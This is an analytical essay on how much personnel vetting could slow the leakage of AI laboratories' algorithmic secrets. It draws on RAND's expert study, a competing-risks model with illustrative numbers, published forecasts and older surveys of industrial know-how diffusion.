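# How much loss of AI algorithmic secrets could personnel vetting prevent?

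## Algorithmic secrets, vetting and the ways know-how leaves a laboratory

The companies that build the most capable AI models rely on computing power, data and methods. They once published most of their methods, but the leading laboratories now keep the best ones secret. Both the laboratories and the US government worry that rivals, above all China, will obtain them. One proposed defence is personnel vetting, which uses checks before and after hiring to judge whether a person should have access to sensitive material. Governments have long vetted the people who handle military and intelligence secrets. How well vetting could protect AI methods depends on how those methods leave a company, and the people who take them out often mean no harm.

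### What counts as an algorithmic secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by raising its performance or lowering its running cost. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner has not published. The definition excludes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and raw datasets, as well as textbook knowledge unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. A company can lock a file of weights on a few servers, but a method is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

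Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a trend in which better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained a year's worth of such methods, having had none of them before, could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

Some secrets are simple enough for a competent researcher to pick up from a short talk. The standard example is attention, the core of the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that modern language models still use. The model compares every word in a passage with every other word at once, whereas older designs worked through the passage in order, and AI chips can run these comparisons efficiently in parallel. Experts at RAND's workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone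 call or a chat at a party.

Other secrets are much larger. A company's complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and someone who heard a summary of it would learn little more than that it existed. To reproduce it, a rival would want the code itself, and probably also some of the engineers who have run it and know which settings fail. What those engineers know is called tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

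The size of a secret is a poor guide to its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how much a secret is worth and how easy it is to defend, so some of the most valuable secrets may be short enough to give away in conversation. Size does matter for vetting, though. Copying thirty thousand lines of code takes a deliberate act, and an investigator has at least some chance of finding the motive behind it. A person with no motive to leak can still give away a compact idea, or take the tacit half of a long recipe to a new job.

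Algorithmic secrets also lose their value over time, because another group may find the same method through its own research (independent rediscovery) or a better method may replace it. Protection therefore preserves a laboratory's advantage for a limited time, in some cases only weeks.

### What vetting consists of

Vetting starts with checks on an applicant's identity, past jobs, degrees and criminal record, and on whether their name appears on a government list of restricted persons. The identity check is more than a formality. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, the AI company Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

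Vetting next examines foreign contacts. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) explains that US arms-export rules already list what an employer might look for: regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Vetting also covers finances, since a person in debt is easier to bribe. The US government's criteria for granting security clearances, SEAD-4, cover financial vulnerability as well as foreign influence and foreign preference. For the most sensitive posts, investigators add a long questionnaire and interviews with the applicant and people who know them. After hiring, continuous vetting repeats the record checks, because circumstances change.

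A private company can do only part of this vetting. A California law requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an applicant to disclose the investigation's nature and scope in writing, obtain the applicant's consent and let them request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since no company wants to show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

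People often use "vetting" for two other things, and the confusion matters for everything that follows.

A government clearance combines vetting with duties such as reporting travel and relationships, submitting papers for review and keeping secrets for life. In RAND's scheme of five security levels, screening of new staff begins at level three. Travel approval, relationship reporting and publication review begin at level four. National clearances begin only at level five, along with bans on remote work and possibly on-site living quarters. The duties apply to honest and dishonest people alike, and a researcher who needs permission before giving a talk will probably leak less through talks, whatever the background check found. If a cleared programme kept its secrets, that by itself is therefore weak evidence that vetting works, because the duties may have prevented the leaks. Relationship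 reporting is hard to classify because it is a duty that also provides information for continued vetting.

The other is control over information, mainly through compartmentalisation, which divides secrets so that each person knows only the part their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under a need-to-know rule, Dr Chen gets a summary. At the strictest level, she does not know who works on the recipe, and her question goes through an administrator who cannot see the technical content. Dr Chen is equally trustworthy in all three cases, but the amount she could give away differs.

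Laboratories already do some of this. The Financial Times reported, in Constantin's summary, that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and that Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building other staff cannot enter. (Export licensing of foreign employees' access to controlled technology is a separate legal tool again, and turns on nationality and the technology involved.)

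### Who intends what

Official definitions of insider risk are broad. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes one that covers harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes both a paid spy and a talkative engineer. Separating these cases by intention helps show what vetting can prevent.

| Route | The insider | The recipient | Typical forms | Can a check on trustworthiness touch it? |
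|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider theft | Transfers the secret deliberately | Usually a collector, sometimes the thief's own new company | Bribed, blackmailed or planted employees; self-motivated copying of files | Yes, in part |
| Elicitation | Does not realise what is happening | Is collecting | Friendly technical questions at a conference or online | Barely |
| Benign diffusion | Means no harm | Means no harm | Job moves, shop talk, papers, independent rediscovery | Hardly at all |
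| Outside attack | Plays no part | Is collecting | Hacking, surveillance from outside, distillation | No |

Vetting can prevent only part of insider theft because some thieves are harder to detect than others. Background checks are designed to find people such as an employee with large debts and undeclared foreign income. A planted employee is harder to find, since a capable state can train an agent and build up a convincing career before the agent applies. Blackmail often works gradually. The target does a small favour, then learns that it was a crime. Someone trapped this way in their third year may have been honest when first vetted, so only continued checks have any chance of noticing.

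In intelligence work, elicitation means drawing secrets out of an unwitting person through seemingly innocent conversation. AI researchers are vulnerable to it because they like to talk about their work and cannot always tell which details their employer regards as secret. The victim would pass almost any background check, since there is nothing to find. A review of foreign contacts might occasionally catch the person seeking the secrets, but training is the more natural remedy. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms now teach staff to recognise "honeypots", agents who use romance or sex to get close to a target.

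Benign diffusion involves no wrongdoer on either side for vetting to catch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not even recognise that what they know is proprietary. Vetting could still reduce this kind of loss slightly. An investigator may find a history of careless handling of secrets and keep out a few of the people most likely to talk, and any process that rejects applicants leaves fewer people who know the secret. Neither effect has much to do with loyalty. Vetting has no effect on independent rediscovery, because the rival's researchers reach the idea without help from anyone at the laboratory.

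Outside attacks include distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's outputs. This requires only access to the model. Other incidents are harder to classify as outside attack or insider theft. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room, and former employees told reporters they were not surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). This was insider theft if an employee planted the device, but if an intruder did, no check on staff would have helped. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that companies need tighter limits on what employees can access, which is a control on information.

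### Two views of the problem

Some people see insiders as a leading threat and vetting as the direct answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people then had access to the most important secrets of the American laboratories, with almost no background checks and almost no separation between teams, though perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. A laboratory could vet those few, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. Aschenbrenner thought only the government could protect the secrets from the strongest states, using clearances, regular integrity tests and research confined to secure rooms.

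Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms as evidence that this is feasible. Their employees could destroy the firm's edge in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms keep their secrets. This may be due to something other than vetting. Trading firms commonly pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, which restrains honest people and involves no judgement of their character.

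Policy has since moved some way in this direction. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence, joint testing and the protection of data centres, but this wording does not require anyone to carry out vetting. The same clause singles out malicious distillation, which vetting cannot stop.

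The July 2026 proposal in Just Security is more specific. Most staff would face only checks of immigration status and government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a government clearance investigation. The proposal's main purpose is to let foreign researchers keep working at American laboratories, and its tiers are based on access to models and weights. It is not obvious which tier would apply to a researcher who knows a valuable training recipe, but the principle that scrutiny should grow with the damage a person could do would seem to put them near the top.

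Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic also told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting. Aschenbrenner's description of laboratories with almost no background checks is therefore out of date for at least one laboratory.

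The opposing view is that most know-how leaves with honest people in the ordinary course of their work, when they change employers, compare notes with friends or give talks. On this view, vetters are looking for the wrong thing because they look for disloyalty. Some of the best support for it is in Situational Awareness itself, where Aschenbrenner complained that researchers gossiped about secrets at San Francisco parties and that anyone could look through the office windows. He also worried that a Chinese laboratory might offer a researcher $100 million. The laboratory would be after secrets, but the researcher may see the offer as a career move, and a clean background check beforehand would not have ruled that out. RAND's experts also put careless talk high among their worries, and the study makes compartmentalisation its central principle.

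Defenders of vetting can reasonably reply that theft could account for much of the damage even if honest leaks are far more numerous. A thief working for a foreign state chooses the most valuable secrets, takes the files as well as the idea, and delivers both to the recipient the government fears most. Gossip spreads only fragments, largely among people in the same city.

The harm from a leak depends heavily on who receives the secret. When a researcher moves from one American company to another, the first company loses part of its advantage, but the country keeps the know-how and now has two firms that can use it. Any national loss comes later and indirectly, because more people know the secret and the second firm may guard it less well. The harm also depends on the recipient's resources, since a stolen training recipe is worth little to a group without the chips, data and engineers to use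 it, unless that group sells it on.

Two terms help quantify the disagreement. The leak rate is the chance per month that a given secret reaches a given rival by a given route. The removable share is the fraction of the total leak rate, across all routes, that vetting would eliminate. A company counts leaks to all its competitors, while a government worried about China counts only leaks that end there. If theft accounts for a larger proportion of leaks to China than of leaks to nearby competitors, the same vetting programme will have a larger removable share for the government than for the company that runs it.

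## A model of how much leakage vetting can remove

A rival that wants a particular secret needs only one route to work, so the owner's advantage ends when the fastest route succeeds. Statisticians call this situation competing risks. For example, if a machine can fail through its motor or its wiring, fitting a perfect motor gains some time, but the wiring will still fail eventually. Similarly, vetting can delay the loss of a secret by reducing insider theft, but it leaves nearly every other route unchanged.

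### Adding up the routes

Suppose each route leaks independently at a constant rate. The total leak rate, L, is then the sum of the separate rates. The secret lasts 1/L months on average, and the chance that the rival has it by month t is 1 − exp(−Lt). If L is 1/6 per month, secrets last six months on average. About 63% of such secrets will have leaked by then, because a few long-lived ones raise the average.

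Suppose insider theft accounts for a share s of the leak rate L, and vetting prevents a fraction e of that theft. The removable share of total leakage is then se. Vetting lowers the leak rate to L(1 − se) and raises the mean time to loss to 1/(L(1 − se)).

The removable share of leakage is theft's share, s, multiplied by the fraction of thefts that vetting stops, so it is often small. If theft accounts for a fifth of leakage, a programme that stops half of all thefts removes only a tenth of the total. Even perfect vetting cannot remove more than s. The time gained grows faster than the share of leakage removed. Removing 10% of the leak rate lengthens a secret's expected life by 11%, removing half doubles it, and removing 90% makes it ten times as long. Vetting therefore adds little time when secrets leak by several routes, but a great deal when theft is almost the only route.

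### Two illustrative secrets

Nobody has measured the inputs below, so their values are illustrative. The 40% for e is a placeholder that only research on screening can replace.

Suppose L is 1/6 per month for a compact idea that a researcher could explain over lunch, with a quarter of that coming from theft. For an engineering recipe, which a rival can hardly pick up from conversation, suppose theft runs at 1/15 per month and all other routes together at 1/30, so theft makes up two thirds of the total.

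| Secret | Vetting | Mean time to loss | Chance of loss within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact idea | None | 6 months | 86% |
| Compact idea | Prevents 40% of theft | 6.7 months | 83% |
| Compact idea | Perfect | 8 months | 78% |
| Engineering recipe | None | 10 months | 70% |
| Engineering recipe | Prevents 40% of theft | 13.6 months | 59% |
| Engineering recipe | Perfect | 30 months | 33% |

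Vetting keeps the compact idea secret for about three weeks longer. A company that did no vetting but managed to halve leakage through all the other routes would keep the idea secret for 9.6 months on average, which is longer than perfect vetting could achieve.

The recipe gains 3.6 months from vetting of the same quality. Part of the difference is that the recipe leaks more slowly even without vetting, but most of it comes from s. Two people could therefore agree on how well background checks work and still disagree on whether vetting is worthwhile, because they have different secrets in mind.

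### How many people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the risk of theft rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose 500 people hold a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 500, or 61%, so the chance of at least one theft is 39%. Vetting that halves each person's risk lowers the chance of at least one theft to 22%. Cutting the number of holders to 50, without any vetting, lowers it to 5%. To match that with 500 holders, vetting would have to cut each person's risk by 90%.

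How much vetting helps also depends on how many thieves a company should expect. In this example the expected number is 0.5 a year, and halving it lowers the chance of at least one theft in a year from 39% to 22%. If the expected number were ten, the chance would still be over 99% after halving it. The drop in percentage points is largest when the expected number is about 1.4, where halving it lowers the chance from 75% to 50%.

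Restricting access also reduces leaks through routes that vetting barely affects. Someone who never learned the recipe cannot mention it at a party or take it to a new employer. However, restricting access does not prevent independent rediscovery, and it is harder to apply to compact secrets, where the high-level idea may be all that a rival needs. Aschenbrenner's estimate in Situational Awareness that dozens of people need to know covers only implementation details, and he allowed that more people may need the high-level idea.

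*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) applied a headcount-based formula outside AI, modelling how long a conspiracy could stay hidden given the number of people involved and the time elapsed. The University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* explains that Grimes used three real conspiracies, including Prism, the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, to estimate the chance that any one person reveals the secret. The estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 500 holders would have a 0.2% chance of a leak each year instead of 39%.

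The gap is large, but the two numbers measure different things. Grimes deliberately overestimated the number of conspirators and the time before exposure, which lowers the estimated risk per person. The model also concerns public exposure, whereas an employee who sells a training recipe to one competitor would want to keep the sale secret.

The commenter nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes modeled conspiracies with changing membership using a formula that holds only for a constant headcount. A model of AI companies could easily repeat this mistake, because they grow quickly and may then restrict access suddenly. If the number of holders falls steadily from 500 to 50 over a year, using the final number gives a 5% chance of theft, while adding up the risk as it changes gives 24%. The 450 people who lost access still remember any secret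 that existed at the start of the year, so even 24% is too low for those secrets, and restricting access protects them much less than it protects new ones.

### Published forecasts

Few people have put numbers on the leakage of AI secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate the impact of particular thefts and pointed instead to Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development. Dean estimates how many people at a fictional leading US company have access to at least a tenth of its most useful recent secrets, and how many of them are actively leaking to China, as spies or under coercion.

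| Date | People with access | Compromised | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Between December 2026 and April 2027 the number of compromised people falls from 20 to three, but the share stays at 1%, so all of the improvement comes from cutting the number of people with access. Dean expects the company to do this by dismissing some staff and dividing information among the rest, while AI takes over more of the research. The last spy also loses access this way, when the group shrinks from 200 to 100.

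If Dean's starting figures are right, vetting would be unlikely to keep the company free of spies. Among 1,000 people who each have an independent 0.5% risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is above 99%, and halving the individual risk only lowers it to 92%. Fewer spies could still mean less damage, because each sees only some of the secrets.

Dean's 0.5% comes from a rough count of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. A second estimate comes from a poll of ten participants at an online security workshop in January 2025. On average, they put the chance at 51% that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. If the risks are independent, that is about 0.36% per person. The sample is tiny, and an average near 50% can hide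 sharp disagreement. The poll's wording is still useful because participants were estimating the risk that remains after selection.

These percentages are the share of people already compromised, whereas the 0.1% in the headcount example is a yearly risk. If 0.1% of staff turned each year and nobody caught them, the share would reach 0.36% in about 3.6 years. The inputs are therefore closer than the severalfold difference suggests, though any of them could still be wrong.

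The forecast doesn't give a value for s. Dean notes that around 1,000 employees could probably reproduce important secrets from memory, which matters for poaching as well as espionage. Dean also mentions other routes, such as phishing or an intrusion into the company's messaging system, but gives no leak rate for these or for poaching. Without those rates, a reader can estimate how many spies a company has but not what fraction of its losses they cause.

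The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closer to estimating the total. It compares ways of running AI research under a US–China agreement and estimates what fraction of algorithms would leak to others under each. If nearly all research were public, only about 67% would leak, because some datasets and settings would stay hidden. If researchers worked inside a guarded boundary but could come and go, about 47% would leak, mainly through what they remembered. If they lived on site and could send nothing out, about 14% would leak. The plan describes these estimates as very rough and gives no time period for them.

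If the 47% and the 14% cover the same length of time, the formula 1 − exp(−Lt) implies that confinement cuts the leak rate by about 76%, whatever that time is. This is far more than the 10% and 27% that vetting removes in the two illustrative cases. The figure is hard to apply to an ordinary company, because the people inside the boundary would include auditors from both governments, some of whom would probably report what they saw. Confinement also restricts everyone, without judging who is trustworthy. Even so, these forecasters evidently think that most leakage depends on people being able to leave.

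In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China, by any route, within 12 to 24 months. If that means a 95% chance of loss by month 24, L is about 1/8 per month, between the values for the compact idea and the recipe. The window closed in June 2026, and public evidence is not enough to tell whether he was right.

### Where the assumptions fail

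A self-motivated thief whom a company turns away no longer threatens that company, but an intelligence service that fails to place an agent still has the motive and money to try another route, and may do so. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough at a company with relaxed security. If half of the thefts that vetting prevents happen by other routes instead, e is effectively 20%, and the recipe lasts 11.5 months on average instead of 13.6. Other routes seem unlikely to replace all of the prevented thefts, since they may be slower or easier to detect.

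Routes can also depend on one another in ways that make vetting more effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attack campaigns typically chain several methods. If hackers need an employee to plug in a device or explain which files matter, removing that employee also stops the hack. In such cases s is larger than one would estimate from a count of straightforward thefts.

Leaks depend on each other in a different way when a single spy stays for years and passes on everything. The recipe example has an average theft rate of 1/15 per month, but perhaps one company in three has a spy who leaks at 1/5 per month and the others have none. The average chance of losing the recipe within a year is then 53% before vetting, compared with 70% in the simple model. If vetting keeps out 40% of the spies, the chance falls to 45%. The average benefit is eight percentage points instead of eleven,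 and most companies gain nothing because they had no spy, while a few avoid losing nearly everything. A company cannot easily tell which group it belongs to, so it might reasonably buy vetting as insurance.

The model also treats every leak as equally harmful, but a theft may do far more damage than gossip. Suppose theft causes a quarter of the leaks across all of a laboratory's secrets, and each theft does three times as much harm as any other leak. Theft then causes half of the harm, so vetting that prevents 40% of theft prevents 20% of the harm, though only 10% of the leaks. This is probably the best argument for vetting on these numbers. But state-trained agents are probably both the most harmful thieves and the hardest to detect, so e could be well below average for their thefts.

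Partial leaks can also add up. A rival who hears only that a method works knows where to look and may quickly rediscover the rest. An apparently harmless remark can therefore raise the leak rate on a route that seemed separate.

Obsolescence reduces the gains further, because delaying a leak has no value once a better method has replaced the secret. Suppose each secret becomes obsolete after a year on average, at a constant rate. The recipe then stays exclusive and useful for 5.5 months without vetting and 6.4 months with it, a gain of less than one month, compared with 3.6 months without obsolescence. The compact idea goes from 4 months to 4.3. Vetting looks most useful for secrets that are hard to pick up casually and will stay valuable for years.

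### What a few months are worth

How much a delay matters depends on how close the race is. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the leading American company zero to two months ahead of its American rivals, where the original scenario had three to nine. An extra three weeks on every compact idea would be a large part of a lead that small. However, these companies can also get compact ideas by hiring each other's staff, so s may well be lower than 25% for them, and the delay would then be shorter.

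Estimates of the American lead over China vary widely. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests Chinese models have largely closed the gap in quality. On Sacks's figure, a delay of 0.7 months is about a tenth of the lead, and 3.6 months is roughly half.

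Delays can also be measured in extra computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. On that trend, a rival whose methods are held back by 0.7 months needs about 6% more computing power, and one held back by 3.6 months needs 37% more. For comparison, Aschenbrenner guesses that US export controls on chips raise computing costs for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. Both percentages assume that vetting delays every secret equally, with no switching and no obsolescence, so they overstate its effect.

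The model should also count how much vetting slows the laboratory's own research. Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow research by 10%, and argues that the country should still prefer this to having everything stolen. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress each year, which is more than the 0.7 months that vetting gains for compact ideas. But his 10% covers a whole package of measures, and vetting alone should slow research much less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists both the importance of algorithmic secrets and the cost of protecting them as open questions.

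Aschenbrenner wants a long lead mainly for safety. He argues that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of only one to two months would mean a breakneck race. Neither delay in the worked examples is long enough to turn the shorter lead into the longer one.

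## What security experts and research managers say about how know-how leaks

Nobody has measured theft's share of leakage for AI, a figure required for the model. The nearest substitute is the opinion of people with relevant experience. In 2025 RAND asked security specialists how someone might take secrets from an AI company. In the 1980s economists asked research managers in American industry how firms learned about each other's technology. The security specialists worried most about people, while the managers thought a firm's own research was the best way to catch up with a rival. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because each group was asked a question that left out much of what concerned the other.

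### How RAND questioned its experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts to learn the reasoning behind their judgements.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain an algorithmic secret without permission. RAND had already described 38 of them in an earlier study of how to protect model weights. The six additions are former employees, elicitation, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets. Most of these matter little for weights, because the files are too large to copy by looking at a screen, but someone can learn a method that way.

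The experts judged whether attackers at five levels of ability could use each route. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a few days and $1,000. The third level covers both a criminal group of about ten professionals with $1 million and a dishonest employee, who has less money but is already inside. At the fifth level, a state spends years and up to $1 billion on a single operation with about 1,000 specialists.

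Each expert gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into scores from one to five. A score of five therefore seems to mean that nearly every expert thought the attack was possible. An attack with that score could still be difficult or rare.

RAND published a written summary of the panel's ratings with the study, but not the scores. The chapter on attack routes refers readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, and the scores are not in the other appendices either. Without them, nobody outside the project can tell whether the panel thought bribery more feasible than planting an employee, or how far its members disagreed.

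### What the experts feared

According to that summary, the participants consistently put human intelligence first. This means spying through people instead of computers, and the study lists seven routes for it. Vetting has some chance of stopping four of them, in which the attacker bribes or persuades an employee, blackmails one, seduces one, or trains someone to apply for a job. Vetting individual staff does little about the other three, which are elicitation, former employees, and pressure on the company as a whole, for instance from an investor who builds up financial leverage and then demands access.

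The panel's top category therefore includes both disloyal and loyal employees. In explaining why it came first, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress the loyal ones, who give away information in casual conversation, in conference talks and at social events. They call this a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address, and background checks largely cannot address it either.

The panel judged that attackers at every level could get secrets through former employees, including the amateur with $1,000. Only a few other routes were that accessible, among them exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software components. The researchers attributed this mainly to human and procedural failures by the defender, since the attacker needs little skill.

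RAND treats leaks by former employees as one route, whether they sell secrets, share them out of conviction, or use them unwittingly in a new job. Its only example is an alleged theft. US prosecutors accused someone of uploading a technology company's files and leaving to start a business. RAND suggests confidentiality agreements, screening when people leave, and clear warnings about the consequences of sharing. These might restrain an honest person who is unsure of the rules, and none of them requires judging someone's character before hiring.

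### Where vetting comes in

RAND matches its five security levels to the five levels of attacker. Each level keeps the measures of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures for staff | How the company divides information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements | No division |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures | Managers share research only with teams that need it |
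| 3 | A criminal group or a dishonest employee | Screening of new hires, monitoring of behaviour, spot checks | Formal compartments, enforced by software |
| 4 | A state agency using 100 people and $10 million | Reporting of relationships, travel approval, compulsory holidays | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation | National clearances, no remote work | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

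New-hire screening is one of 37 measures that RAND lists at level three, and seven of the others concern compartments. This count slightly understates the role of personnel checks, since RAND also carries over general staff controls from the earlier study of weights without listing them again. The absence of screening from the lower levels does not mean that the experts thought it useless, because level three is the first level designed to stop a dishonest employee.

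They agreed overwhelmingly that insiders and human-intelligence operations are primary risks and that companies should invest in personnel security. But personnel security, as the study describes it, also includes monitoring what staff do and managing how they leave, so someone who supports it may still expect little from a background check.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe planting agents as employees as costly but highly effective, and note that a state may have trained them long before it chose the company as a target. They say that planted employees remain hard to detect even at level four, and that the clearances at level five are a more direct defence, "though still imperfect".

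Level four therefore assumes that a spy may get in. It tries to limit what the spy can learn, using measures that don't depend on having judged anyone's character correctly. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a planted employee should see only one area of research. The company can also give different groups slightly different versions of a training recipe. If one version turns up at a competitor, the company knows which group it came from. Compulsory holidays can also help expose a spy, because a colleague who takes over the work for two weeks may notice something odd.

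Compartments also reduce the number of people who know a whole secret, which can make a large difference in the model. Clearances would have some of the same effect. At level five, RAND would limit access to people within a single country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. That would sharply reduce the number of people with access at a laboratory with many foreign researchers. Like the duties attached to a clearance, this could reduce leaks even if the vetting judged character poorly.

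### What the ratings cannot show

The experts rated whether each attack could happen, not how often it does, so their ratings can't be used to estimate theft's share of leakage. For example, the list of 44 attacks includes a military takeover of the building. A powerful state could carry that out, but it presumably accounts for almost none of the know-how that companies lose.

The same problem affects a 2016 experiment cited by RAND, though its results sound much stronger. Friendly hackers visited the offices of 46 companies in eight countries and tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment shows that looking works when someone tries it, but it didn't measure how many real visitors try, and a company would seldom find out if one did.

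The study also covers only unauthorised acquisition, so its 44 routes leave out independent rediscovery. Even with the full scores, therefore, nobody could work out what share of all losses comes from theft.

RAND lists four panel experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human-intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. AI researchers seem better placed than security staff to say how freely their colleagues talk, or which secrets a competent rival would soon discover on its own.

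Professional background influenced some of the answers. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost. A panel with more AI researchers might have ranked the threats differently. But security specialists probably know of incidents that companies never made public, so their worries deserve some weight even without published numbers.

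### How managers said they learned from rivals

The best older evidence on ordinary leakage comes from *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), which reports answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, from drugs to semiconductors. The firms were all publicly traded and spent substantially on research, so small start-ups were under-represented.

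The managers answered as observers of their industry, so nobody had to reveal their own firm's practices. In one question, they rated how effective various methods were for learning about a competitor's new technology, on a scale from one (not at all effective) to seven (very effective). These are the average ratings.

| Method of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
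| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The column for processes is more relevant, since a training method is a way of making something and customers never see it directly. Independent research ranks first in that column and conversation ranks last. Hiring is in the middle, too close to the channels ranked next to it for their order to mean much.

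"Independent research" covers a little more than rediscovery. One manager who tested the questionnaire described doing research to work out what a competitor had done, which also helped the firm's other projects. A firm doing this may already know that the competitor has succeeded, and perhaps roughly how. So some of what managers credited to their own laboratories may have started with a leak.

The averages also hide large differences between industries. Levin and colleagues sorted the 130 lines of business into three groups by how firms learned about new processes. In the largest group, with 68 lines, managers rated independent research at 5.0 and hiring at only 3.7. In a second group of 43 lines, they rated hiring highest at 5.1 and conversation second at 4.8, while independent research got 4.6. The researchers warn that the groups did not fit the data very well. Even so, in perhaps a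 third of these industries, know-how seems to have spread mainly through people.

AI may well resemble that second group. Its methods are often compact, its researchers move between a handful of firms, and rivals cannot take a training run apart to see how it works. If so, the overall averages understate how much AI know-how spreads through people. The averages would still be a poor argument for vetting, because most of the recruitment and professional contact that the managers described was presumably benign.

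### Engineers who traded with the competition

Conversation received the lowest average rating, but in at least one industry it was a routine way to get technical help. In *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, Eric von Hippel (1986) described process engineers at American steel minimills (small steelworks that typically melt scrap) who regularly traded proprietary know-how with engineers at competing mills. In the version published in 1987, he noted that engineers also traded with firms that were not rivals.

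The engineers had good reason to do this, because solving a problem in-house could be slow and expensive, and the people most likely to know the answer worked at firms with similar equipment. Von Hippel (1988) asked in *The Sources of Innovation* whether those people would share what they knew with a competitor's employees, and the answer was "quite uniformly yes" in at least one industry and probably in many others.

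Von Hippel analysed the trading as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two parties both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to take without giving. Suppose a furnace repair method is worth $50,000 to the mill that receives it, and giving it away costs the other mill $10,000 in lost advantage. If each mill supplies one such method, both end up $40,000 ahead. An engineer who takes without giving saves the mill $10,000 once, but will probably get no help the next time.

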